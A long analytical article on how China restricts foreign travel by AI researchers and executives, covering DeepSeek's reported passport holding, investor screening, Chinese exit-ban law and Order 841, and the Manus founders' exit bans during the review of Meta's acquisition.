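Officials feared leaks of confidential information, and they also feared that a foreign government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The precedent was Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecommunications company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. Her case probably explains why the advice also covered travel to American allies.

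According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported concerns that American companies might obtain advanced Chinese technology through acquisitions or licensing agreements, and that skilled people might move abroad for good.

The advice was better suited to preventing arrests than to stopping licensing deals or emigration. American police can't arrest an executive who stays in Hangzhou, but a founder there can still negotiate a licence by video call. A researcher who has decided to emigrate is also unlikely to change their mind because an official advised against the trip.

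Officials did not discourage contact with foreigners inside China. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said participants from around the world were still welcome at an AI summit China planned for the summer of 2025. Chinese researchers could meet foreign colleagues there without risking arrest abroad.

### Two trips that did not happen

The Journal gave two examples of founders who stayed at home. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, a few weeks after his company released R1. The founder of another major Chinese AI startup, who isn't named in the summaries, cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing.

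The cancelled American trip is better evidence of official pressure, because the Journal's report connected it to an instruction. It also shows that officials were restricting at least one founder before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so the model's success can't have been the only reason for the restrictions.

Liang's reasons are less clear. Timsina reports only that he declined. The Asia Business Daily attributes his decision to the official directives, but he was running a small company that had suddenly become world-famous, and he may have been too busy.

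### From reporting a trip to asking permission

Executives who travelled despite the advice had to tell the authorities their plans before leaving and, after returning, report what they had done and whom they had met. The Tom's Hardware account of an earlier reporting duty for some AI engineers may refer to the same instructions, although it mentions only the advance report. None of these accounts names the office that received the reports.

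The conversation after the trip was probably more useful to officials than the advance notice. A founder who expects questions about every meeting has a reason to avoid those that would be awkward to explain, such as lunch with an American company that wants to buy the business. Officials can also learn which foreign firms and investors are approaching Chinese laboratories. But they depend on the traveller to come back and answer honestly.

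The approval rule of May 2026 lets the authorities refuse trips they could previously only discourage. It also seems to cover more destinations, since Reuters mentions no limit on which countries it applies to. The 2025 advice concerned the United States and its allies, and The Asia Business Daily mentions the duty to report only for visits to Western countries. An Alibaba researcher who could fly to Dubai in 2025 without reporting the trip might have needed permission a year later.

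Approval also makes officials more responsible for what happens on the trip. In 2025, an executive who decided that a visit to California was necessary and ended up in an American court would have had mainly himself to blame. An official who approves such a visit may share the blame, but gains little when a trip goes well. Officials therefore have an incentive to refuse or delay doubtful applications, even if the government as a whole wants Chinese companies to sell abroad.

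The earlier reports may also have helped agencies decide whom to put on the list. A year of itineraries and meetings would show which researchers foreign companies most wanted to see, a rough measure of each researcher's importance. There is no evidence that agencies used the reports this way.

### The restrictions at DeepSeek

On March 14, 2025, two weeks after the Journal's story, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of the American technology news site The Information reported a more direct restriction in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told them that in recent weeks its executives had barred some employees who worked on AI models from travelling abroad freely.

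The word "freely" suggests that these employees could still travel with permission. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing The Information, similarly reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was keeping the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country without approval.

It is slightly unclear which company held the passports. Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025) first names High-Flyer, then attributes to The Information the claim that DeepSeek itself had taken them. Liang was a founder of both companies, so the difference may matter little in practice, but an employee who wanted to take legal action would need to know whether their employer or its parent held the passport.

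Firstpost quotes Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, as saying the restrictions were meant to stop staff from disclosing confidential information that could amount to "trade secrets or even state secrets". NDTV says that Robison cited three unnamed sources. The Information also had three sources for the travel restrictions, so Robison was probably summarising its report, not confirming it independently.

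The word "could" matters here, because no account suggests that the government had formally classified any of DeepSeek's work, which would have made the staff who handled it subject to the secrecy law. Trade secrets are a simpler explanation, since any company wants to protect its unpublished methods from competitors. DeepSeek releases its model weights for free, but its staff may still know a lot about how to train the next model.

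The number of people affected is unknown, but DeepSeek had only about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

### Screening investors in Zhejiang

Two other people told The Information that the Zhejiang government had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

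DeepSeek had so far avoided outside investors, partly because they might push it to commercialise its products too quickly. But The Information had reported on February 19, 2025 that the company was considering outside funding for the first time, so the screening began just as investors had more reason to visit.

A government that controls meetings can influence a deal before anyone proposes it. An investor who can't meet Liang will find it hard to make him an offer, so officials don't have to prohibit a sale. With Manus, by contrast, Beijing had to order Meta to undo its purchase. Screening also addresses the concern about acquisitions that the Journal had reported two weeks earlier, without stopping anyone from travelling.

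Some retellings exaggerated the province's role. NDTV wrote that the government now played a direct part in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. That is possible, but officials can check a visitor's background without having a say in an investment's terms or the final choice of investor.

DeepSeek started raising outside money only the following year. In April 2026, The Information reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by July the company's backers included Tencent and the Chinese battery maker CATL, and that the investment had set a record for a Chinese technology startup's first fundraising. It is unclear whether Zhejiang screened either investor. The large Chinese backers are consistent with official screening but are weak evidence of it, since American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI would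 have discouraged many US funds anyway.

### Who ordered the restrictions

Osawa and Liu attributed the travel restrictions to company executives and the investor screening to the provincial government. Many retellings attributed both to the state. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, but then says that High-Flyer did. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* says that High-Flyer "has been compelled" to store its employees' documents, which implies an official order.

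The phrase "national treasure" changed in a similar way. Osawa and Liu wrote that DeepSeek's sudden fame had given it a status "akin to national treasure", but NDTV and Firstpost wrote that Xi's administration had given the company that label. Their readers might reasonably conclude that the state had taken charge of the company and its staff.

The Decoder was more cautious, and said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the restrictions. There is some evidence for each. The executives had good commercial reasons to act on their own, because their small team had just built R1 and competitors were likely to offer its members jobs. The three sources were also familiar with the company, so they were well placed to know who had given the staff their instructions.

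The timing suggests that the state was involved. Officials in Zhejiang were already advising executives against travel to the United States, and the province began screening DeepSeek's visitors at around the same time. The reported concern about state secrets also suggests state involvement, because a private chatbot company would not normally worry about them unless an official had raised the subject.

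Perhaps officials raised concerns with DeepSeek's leaders, who then borrowed a method that Chinese universities and state-owned firms had used for years. In that case the executives gave the order themselves, but might not have done so without official pressure. This is a guess, and even employees who handed in their passports might not have known what officials said to Liang in private.

### Whether a private employer may hold a passport

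If High-Flyer kept the passports on its own authority and would not return them on request, it was probably breaking Chinese law. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006), no organisation or individual may "illegally seize" a passport. Article 15 allows courts, prosecutors, the police, state security organs and administrative supervision authorities to seize the passports of people involved in a case if this is necessary to handle it. The article does not mention employers, and even the police could not use it to collect the passports of researchers who were not involved in any case.

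Employment law also restricts the practice. Article 9 of the National People's Congress' *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) bars employers from keeping an employee's identity card "or other certificates" when hiring them. A passport would count as such a document. If an employer breaks this rule, Article 84 says the local labour department must order the employer to return the document by a deadline and must penalise the employer under other relevant laws.

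High-Flyer could argue that Article 9 covers only recruitment, and that DeepSeek's researchers already worked there when they gave up their passports. It is unclear how a Chinese court would rule on this. The Passport Law has no such limit, so winning the argument would not be enough to make holding the passports lawful.

The company could also argue that its employees had handed in their passports voluntarily. It would merely be storing the passports if it returned them on request. But NDTV's account suggests that it returned them only after approving a trip, which would be hard to describe as voluntary. Both laws use the Chinese verb 扣押, which usually means to seize something or withhold it from its owner. Another English translation of the Passport Law has "illegally hold or detain" where the first has "illegally seize", and this wording better fits a passport kept in a company safe.

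A clause in the employment contract might not help the company either, because a researcher who signed it could still challenge it under Article 26 of the Labor Contract Law. That article makes a contract wholly or partly invalid if it conflicts with mandatory legal rules, if the employer uses it to deny workers their rights, or if the employer obtained it by coercion.

An informal request from the government would probably not make it lawful to hold the passports. Public universities that hold passports can cite written rules on state personnel, but those rules do not normally apply to employees of a hedge fund or a private AI company. The secrecy law might apply if DeepSeek's staff were classified personnel, but its requirement that they get approval to travel does not obviously allow a private employer to keep their passports.

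### Why the law offers little protection

The penalties for employers are weak. The Passport Law sets fines for people who sell passports or obtain them by fraud, but no specific penalty for an employer that illegally holds one. Article 84 of the Labor Contract Law leaves the penalty for keeping identity documents to other laws. It sets a fine of 500 to 2,000 yuan per person for employers that take money or property from staff as security or keep a departing employee's belongings. Even if the highest rate applied to all 130 people at DeepSeek, the total would be 260,000 yuan, which a hedge fund could easily afford.

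An employee also has to find an official willing to act. Anyone who complained to the labour department in Hangzhou would be asking local officials to discipline a company that the provincial government was trying to protect. Few would want to be the first to try, especially if they suspected that the passport policy had come from the government.

Applying for a replacement passport might be easier. Staff at public institutions who are on the police register need their employer's consent for a new passport, but there are no reports that DeepSeek's staff were registered. Article 11 of the Passport Law allows the police to reissue a passport on "justifiable grounds", and an employer's refusal to return the old one might qualify. Falsely claiming to have lost the old one would be risky, because anyone who obtains a passport by fraud can forfeit it and must pay a fine of 2,000 to 5,000 yuan.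 That fine could be higher than the one for an employer that keeps a departing worker's belongings.

Companies can lawfully discourage poaching with non-compete clauses. Articles 23 and 24 of the Labor Contract Law let them agree these clauses with senior managers, senior technicians and other staff who have a duty of confidentiality. A clause can stop someone from joining a competitor for up to two years after leaving, and the company must pay them monthly compensation during that time. But it would not stop a current employee from revealing confidential information at a conference in San Francisco, or protect them from arrest there. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who had moved to the United States. Holding passports deals with all these problems at almost no cost to the company, which may be why it was attractive despite the legal risk.

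### After March 2025

It is not known how long the passports were held. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the restrictions when Analytics Insight covered them in 2025, and neither the company nor any named employee seems to have done so since.

DeepSeek's inclusion in Bloomberg's May 2026 report does not show what happened to the passports. If High-Flyer still had them, the new rule would be easy to enforce. If it had returned them, government approval may have replaced the company's own restrictions. The two measures could also have covered different people, since High-Flyer reportedly focused on research and development staff, while the government's list includes founders and executives.

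Only The Next Web seems to have reported that Alibaba or other private AI firms collected passports too, and its account is probably confused.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek asked people who joined after March 2025 for their passports. Doing so would have been harder to defend than collecting them from existing staff, because Article 9 of the Labor Contract Law explicitly covers new recruits.

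## The legal power to stop a citizen from leaving China

Only the state can order border officers to turn a researcher back. Its main powers to do so come from the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, and from Order 841, a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet. Neither requires employees of private companies to ask permission before they travel.

### Article 12 of the statute

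The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) allows citizens to leave the country by default. Under Article 3, the state protects citizens' legitimate rights to leave and return. Article 11 requires them to show a passport to border inspectors, who let them through if everything is in order. China no longer requires an exit visa, as the legal scholar Lili Song explains in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (2022).

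Article 12 lists who may not leave. Its first four items cover people without valid travel documents, convicts who haven't completed their sentences, criminal suspects and defendants, people whom a court has barred over an unfinished civil case, and people serving a no-exit period after a border offence or a deportation from another country. Item 5 covers people who "may endanger national security or interests" and whom "competent departments under the State Council" have decided to stop. Item 6 covers any other case in which a law or administrative regulation forbids departure.

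Item 5 is the broadest of these powers over AI staff, because it can apply to someone who has done nothing wrong. Officials only have to conclude that the person may harm the country's security or "interests". The item sets no time limit. Lili Song found no authoritative definition of national security or interests, of what counts as endangering them, or of which departments have authority.

She reports that officials have used item 5 against dissidents, human rights lawyers and their families, and independent economists and academics. Most of these people have little in common with an engineer at DeepSeek. But the lawyers' families are a relevant precedent for the spouses and children who reportedly now need approval to travel, because officials apparently stopped those families over what a relative did.

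Under the wording of item 5, only a department under the State Council can impose a ban. A provincial government is not such a department, so Zhejiang could not by itself impose one on an Alibaba researcher. If a provincial office or a Communist Party body keeps the list, it would have to persuade a central ministry to act before border officers could use item 5 against anyone.

Item 6 connects the statute to many other rules. Lili Song cites a count of 178 pieces of Chinese legislation with provisions on exit restrictions. Courts use these restrictions heavily. In the three years before March 2019, they banned 34,000 people who had not obeyed judgments, mostly over debts, from leaving China.

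Some Chinese scholars doubt that all these rules are valid. China's Legislation Law allows only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee to authorise restrictions on personal liberty. Chen Qing'an argues, and Lili Song agrees, that an exit ban is arguably such a restriction. If so, the State Council and local governments can't create new grounds for one. On Order 841, the government says the statute authorised it to add grounds, according to an official question-and-answer text republished by Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service. Item 6 supports the government's position because it explicitly recognises administrative regulations, which the State Council makes.

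### What Order 841 added

Premier Li Qiang signed the decree, and the state news agency Xinhua announced it on July 31, 2026, in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) gives July 22 as the date of promulgation. The regulation has only 19 articles, many of them about visa agents and foreigners. According to Song and Guan, officials at a press briefing described its main purpose as filling gaps in the rules on citizens' safety abroad, the entry of foreigners and the agents who handle travel paperwork, a list that did not include exit bans for technology staff.

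Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven articles in Chinese and English. Under Article 3, people who apply to leave must have true and lawful reasons. Immigration officers may question them, ask for documents or electronic data, and refuse to let them leave if they lie or hand over false papers. Anyone who writes an invitation letter for a traveller is responsible for its accuracy. Chen, Duan and Xie, writing for the law firm Han Kun in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (2026), point out that electronic data is new to these checks and that an organisation that issues a false invitation faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan.

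Officers could use Article 3 to find out a lot about an AI engineer's trip. An engineer who mentions a conference might have to show emails from the organisers. But the article lets officers stop people for deceiving them, not for having an unwelcome destination.

Article 4 contains three new grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
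| Administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| Illegal or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after a diplomatic mission or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the return to China |
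| A breach of export control, technology trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No stated term |

The technology ground is potentially the harshest because a ban under it has no fixed term. Unlike someone under a three-year ban, a researcher would not know when the ban would end. Article 65 of the statute requires the authority that imposed a ban to cancel it once the circumstances behind it disappear, but the ministry presumably decides when that has happened.

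The technology ground also requires less proof than the other two. The first ground applies only to someone the police have already punished, whereas the technology ground refers only to a breach and does not mention an earlier fine or conviction. The ministry that wants the ban may therefore also decide whether the breach took place. The breach only has to be capable of endangering technological security, while illegal activity abroad must actually endanger national security. The article also leaves open which rules count, since it refers to export control, technology trade "or other regulations".

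An engineer could break such rules without shipping anything. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, a portable device or a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. Chen, Duan and Xie link this ground to Order 837, the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, in force since July 1, 2026. Its Article 13 prohibits companies from moving export-banned technology abroad by posting technical staff there, guiding foreign colleagues remotely or arranging cross-border training. Moving an engineer to the Singapore office might then be a breach, depending on what the engineer knows and works on there.

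Even so, officials must be able to point to a breach. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an unnamed professor at China People's Police University said the ground applies only if someone has broken the relevant rules and the conduct may also endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan interpret the ground the same way.

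CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). It sees a clear legal basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they have not broken a specific export rule, and cites the reported exit ban on the chief executive of Manus. This reading is hard to reconcile with CISTEC's own translation, in which the technology ground requires a breach. The power CISTEC describes comes instead from item 5 of the statute, which is 13 years older than Order 841.

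### From the ministry to the airport counter

Suppose the commerce ministry concludes that an engineer has given controlled technology to a foreign company, and decides to stop her from leaving China. Under Article 6 of Order 841, it must promptly inform the immigration authorities, who carry out the ban. It must also give her written reasons and tell her how to challenge the decision. Song and Guan say she must get this notice before the ban begins, but Article 6 sets no deadline for the notice.

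The immigration authorities then add her name and details to the border control database. When an officer checks her passport at the airport, the entry appears and the officer refuses to let her through. Article 6 requires the officer to tell her what the ministry's notice provides for, so the ministry controls how much she learns at the counter. If the notice gives no reason, the officer may not know it either. The ban itself does not allow the officer to detain her, but Article 59 of the statute permits on-the-spot questioning of anyone suspected of endangering national security.

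The ministry can withhold notice from a banned person if notifying her could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Article 6 does not require anyone outside the ministry to check whether this is true. The exception could cover almost every ban under item 5, because the ministry has already decided that the person may endanger national security or interests. An engineer banned on the technology ground has a slightly better claim to an explanation. That ground concerns "industrial" and "technological" security, so the ministry would also have to argue that notifying her could affect national security, though it could probably do so easily.

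Secret exit bans are much older than Order 841. Under a 1987 government notice, officials were supposed to tell people about a ban as early as possible rather than wait until they reached the border. According to Lili Song, in practice officials mostly just entered the name in the database, and people typically found out when they tried to leave. Chen Qing'an noted that thousands of travellers at Shanghai's Pudong airport alone had learned of their bans just before boarding.

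Article 6 of Order 841 improves on that practice, at least on paper. It requires a written explanation that includes the available remedies, whereas the 1987 notice allowed officials to inform people verbally. But it also explicitly allows ministries to say nothing in the cases where an explanation would matter most to an AI researcher.

Article 6 does not create a new way to appeal. Someone banned by a government agency can in theory use general laws to ask officials to review the decision (administrative reconsideration) or to sue. Lili Song describes both as difficult in practice because the decisions are opaque. Some people never learned which authority had banned them, so they didn't know whom to challenge.

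A Shanghai passport case shows another obstacle. The city's exit-entry bureau refused to issue Zhao Qinjun a new passport because the police had put him on an internal list of "persons disapproved for exit" as a fraud suspect. Zhao said nobody had charged him or even told him he was a suspect. The court ruled that the bureau had followed the law by relying on the list. It said the police decision to list him was outside the scope of the case, so he would have to challenge that elsewhere. An AI researcher who sued over a refusal at the border might likewise have to challenge a ministry's decision elsewhere, and would have to find out which ministry had made it.

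### The approval rule against these texts

Order 841 can't have been the original basis for the approval requirement, because the requirement predates it. If Song and Guan are right that the order created no new approval regime, it didn't supply a basis afterwards either. The statute gives the requirement little support, because item 6 recognises only laws and administrative regulations, and an unpublished ministry instruction is neither. Under the published texts, a private-sector engineer who doesn't handle state secrets and travels without asking for approval has not broken a rule that border officers can enforce.

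Officials therefore can't use Article 4 to stop a listed engineer who has committed no breach, and would need another power. Song and Guan's statement that nobody may face an exit ban solely because of an occupation or employer is correct for the technology ground. It isn't written in Article 4, but it follows from the requirement of a breach.

Song and Guan's statement is less reassuring about item 5, which requires no breach. A ministry could argue that the engineer knows how to train a model that American companies want to understand, and that national interests may suffer if he leaves. It would not have to argue that his AI work at Alibaba makes him dangerous. So few of the terms in item 5 are defined that it is hard to see what would make this decision unlawful. Song and Guan write for corporate clients who need to know what the new regulation requires, and their note discusses the older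 power only briefly.

The law therefore lets a central ministry stop him. Ministries may use item 5 to enforce the list, but this is only an inference. They could issue a ban when someone without approval books a flight, or ban everyone on the list from the start and lift the ban for each approved trip. Article 65 requires a ban to be cancelled when the reason for it disappears. That might just about allow the second arrangement, though the drafters were probably thinking of bans that end permanently. Either way, border officers could enforce travel approval without a published rule that requires it. No account of the list describes either arrangement.

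Article 13 of the Passport Law also requires the issuing authority to refuse a passport to anyone who a State Council department believes would undermine national security or cause major losses to national interests after leaving China. A refusal would stop a listed engineer only once his current passport expired.

It is also possible that nobody has worked out the legal basis, and that officials have left the question until someone refuses to comply.

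### One invitation, three outcomes

A hypothetical engineer at an AI company in Hangzhou has never broken an export rule. Officials have told him he is on the list, and a conference in Seoul has invited him to speak.

If his company holds his passport and won't release it, border officers must turn him back for lacking a valid travel document, even though no authority has made a decision about him. Article 6 would not help, because it applies only when there is a decision to explain. His dispute is with the company, under the labour and passport laws. If he falsely reports the passport lost to get a new one, immigration officers can refuse him under Article 3 for making a false statement, and if the police detain him for obtaining a passport by fraud, they can add an exit ban of up to three years.

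Now suppose the engineer has his passport and a Korean visa, but the agency has not approved the trip. The border officer finds nothing against his name and has no published ground for stopping him. The officer may ask why he is travelling, and the engineer could be turned back under Article 3 if he says he is on holiday instead of mentioning the conference. If the officer asks whether he has approval, truthfully answering "no" gives the officer no ground to stop him under Article 12 or Order 841. The engineer could still miss the flight if the officer makes a phone call and a ministry issues a ban while he waits.

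He is more likely to face consequences after he returns. His employer might punish him, perhaps because officials asked it to. If his talk revealed controlled technology, a ministry could ban him from leaving on the technology ground, with no stated time limit. It might instead treat the talk as illegal activity abroad that endangered national security, and the ban could then last at most three years. Article 4 does not require officials to choose the ground with the time limit. If the talk was harmless, neither ground would apply, but a ministry could still use item 5 to prevent his next trip.

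If a ministry has already imposed an exit ban, he cannot leave even with a passport, a visa, his employer's permission and approval from the agency that keeps the list, because one authority's permission does not prevent another from banning him. If the ministry has sent him a written notice, he can cancel his talk in time and try to challenge the decision. If it has withheld the notice, he learns of the ban at the counter, and the organisers in Seoul may not hear until the day before his talk.

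### Criticism and official replies

The regulation caused alarm well beyond the AI industry, including among foreign businesses. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, said he hadn't felt any panic until his social media filled with warnings about September 15, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report that ChinaTechNews reposted.

Critics mostly object to the broad terms and the secrecy. *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, cites Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University. He argued that officials now define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without the basic procedural protections promised in the text. This is a fair description of how Article 6 could work, since such a broad definition can justify both the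 ban and the decision not to explain it.

Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, said the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal foundation, and give the agencies more discretion. He was especially concerned about Taiwanese who work in technology, according to *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Beijing replied that the rules would give Taiwanese better legal protection. Shen's government is in a bitter dispute with Beijing, and he overstates his case if he means that every earlier ban lacked a legal basis, because ministries have had item 5 since 2013. His point about secrecy is stronger, because the rules sometimes allow officials to leave people uninformed, which they used to do despite the 1987 notice.

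Chinese authorities responded by reassuring ordinary travellers. A week before the regulation took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, posted that the regulation targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). On September 15 the National Immigration Administration told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the regulation was not meant to impose more controls on ordinary citizens and would not affect tourism, family visits, study or business trips.

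The newspaper accused foreign media of sensationalism, citing Reuters' statement that the rules barred citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security". It has a point, because the Reuters sentence leaves out the breach that Article 4 requires, though Reuters mentions it further down. However, the sentence would have been close to accurate as a description of item 5.

The immigration authority's assurance is probably true for most Chinese travellers, who have no controlled technology to reveal and are of no interest to the commerce ministry. But it offers little reassurance to the tiny fraction of travellers on the list, whose business trips officials may not consider normal. Neither the authority nor the police professor addressed the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported in May.

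The professor also argued that other countries have comparable powers. Experts told the newspaper that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy, and that Australia can refuse or cancel one on security grounds. These powers are closer to the passport refusals in China's own Passport Law than to Article 4. The professor also cited US export controls, under which officials can temporarily bar someone from export transactions, but this doesn't stop that person from travelling.

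Some analysts thought the regulation was partly meant as a warning. Dylan Loh, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said it would "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express. If it is a warning, it could work without many bans, because an engineer unsure whether his conference talk contains controlled technology may decline the invitation to be safe.

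In the same report, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said outsiders would learn how China applies its "wide remit" only once there were cases. By early December 2026, no news report seems to have identified anyone banned on the technology ground. Ministries may not have used that ground yet, but the lack of reports is weak evidence of this, because ministries can withhold the notice and a banned engineer has good reasons not to talk to journalists. Chong pointed to Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in June. The case shows how broadly officials can interpret national security, but not how they apply Article 4, which covers only Chinese citizens.

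The family restrictions are not a known use of Article 4 either, though readers could easily assume that the regulation is their legal basis because 黃 describes the two together. An engineer's husband who teaches music, for example, has probably never had any controlled technology to export, so a ministry that wanted to keep him in China would have to rely on item 5.

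## The exit bans on the founders of Manus

Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao seem to be the only private-sector AI executives named in news reports as unable to leave China. Xiao is the chief executive and Ji the chief scientist of Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks, such as browsing the web and writing reports, with little supervision. When officials stopped them from leaving in March 2026, they were living in Singapore and had sold the company to Meta, the American owner of Facebook.

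### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus began as a Chinese product. Xiao founded his first company in Wuhan around 2015, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis of the case. Engineers at a later company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost that a Singapore company with the same English name had existed since August 2023 and had a Cayman Islands parent.

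The agent came out in March 2025. Chinese state media celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek, according to O'Melveny's client note *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). That spring Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. American rules in force since January restricted investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury soon raised questions about the deal.

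Manus left China almost immediately afterwards, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). It announced its new headquarters in June and closed its Chinese offices in July, according to *Manus案为“新加坡洗白”敲警钟* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. Its head of research and development reportedly gave US export restrictions as an important reason for the move. US policy therefore helped push the company out of China, and Beijing later prevented an American buyer from acquiring it.

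Accounts differ on what happened to the staff. Media reports cited by Chambers say most of the employees in China moved to Singapore, whereas *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) mentions layoffs. Both could be true if Manus relocated its core engineers and dismissed others. By December 2025, it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

Semafor says Beijing reportedly approved the move, but it is unclear which office did so or what Manus told it. If the report is right, officials let the engineers leave and objected only when a large American company wanted to buy the business.

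On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies did not disclose the price, but most press estimates were between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

### The meeting in March

On January 8, 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the sale complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, cross-border data and acquisitions. The ministry has not announced that Manus or Meta broke any of these rules, as Chambers points out.

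Two months later the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned Xiao and Ji, and officials told them they could travel within China but not leave it during the review. Manus began looking for lawyers and consultants to help resolve the matter, according to a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report (Kaur, 2026, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*). Meta said the deal had complied with the law and it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry".

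This may not have been a formal exit ban. The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance not to leave for the time being, according to Chambers. But its headline, which The Wire China lists, says the leaders "Are Restricted From Leaving China" and that Beijing was considering penalties for key figures.

The difference matters legally. The NDRC could have imposed a formal ban on national security grounds, which the founders could in theory have challenged. If officials only advised them to stay, there was no decision to challenge, and border officers might have let them leave. There are no reports that either man tried. They had good reason not to, since they faced possible penalties and the sale of their company was under review.

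On April 2 the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter, as the foreign ministry had in March. The commerce ministry's denial is harder to believe than the foreign ministry's, because it jointly leads the system for reviewing foreign investment with the NDRC, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026). Perhaps the NDRC dealt with the founders without involving the commerce ministry, or the commerce ministry didn't want to confirm the report.

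### Why the order reached a company in Singapore

On April 27 the NDRC announced that its investment review office had prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. The one-sentence statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). O'Melveny notes that this was the first time China had ordered the reversal of a completed deal under its 2021 rules on security reviews of foreign investment. The parties could not appeal, because the Foreign Investment Law makes these decisions final.

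A security review suited the case better than officials' other powers because it required neither a listed technology nor a public explanation. China's list of controlled technologies has no specific entry for AI agents or language models, according to *The Manus Decision* (2026), a note by another law firm, Morgan Lewis, and export controls do not let regulators reverse a completed purchase. The competition authority could have examined the deal, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning.

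Meta, an American company, had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious why a Chinese law on foreign investment applied. That law covers investment within China by foreigners "directly or indirectly". As Chambers reconstructs the argument, engineers in Beijing had created Manus before the product and much of the team moved to Singapore, so Meta indirectly gained control of something built in China when it bought the Singapore company. The word "project" fits this reading because it covers more than one company's shares.

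The argument is plausible, but it comes from a lawyer, not the NDRC. Chambers concedes that the order does not identify the legal link between the Chinese origins and the foreign sale. It is also unclear how much Chinese history a company needs before the rules apply. Xiao's 28% stake in the Beijing company may have mattered a great deal, or it may not have changed the NDRC's decision.

The order doesn't mention staff either, although many commentators think they were a large part of the problem. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, lists the loss of skilled people among the likely reasons for the decision, along with technology, data and an apparent attempt to avoid Chinese regulation. The Next Web concludes that no country has settled whether an AI team can count as an export. The NDRC avoided having to decide this by using the investment rules.

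China still had to make two foreign companies comply. Singapore did not object, and its government said in July that China had not broken local law, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026). But China's power over the parties depended mostly on what they still had in China. Morgan Lewis mentions Meta's business there and the founders' personal and family ties. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but it earns billions of dollars a year from advertising there.

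The founders' presence in China probably added to the pressure, but it could not have settled the matter alone. When 联合早报 checked Singapore's company register on April 28, Meta employees had replaced the directors of Butterfly Effect, and Xiao was no longer on the board. Even if officials had demanded it, he could not have handed the company back without Meta's agreement. By early May, Meta was reportedly preparing to agree.

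### How Meta and Manus separated

Meta first cut the connections between the two businesses. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported that Meta also told its own employees to phase out Manus. By then Meta had owned the company for five months, and its engineers would keep what they had learned from Manus staff even if Meta returned the shares and deleted files.

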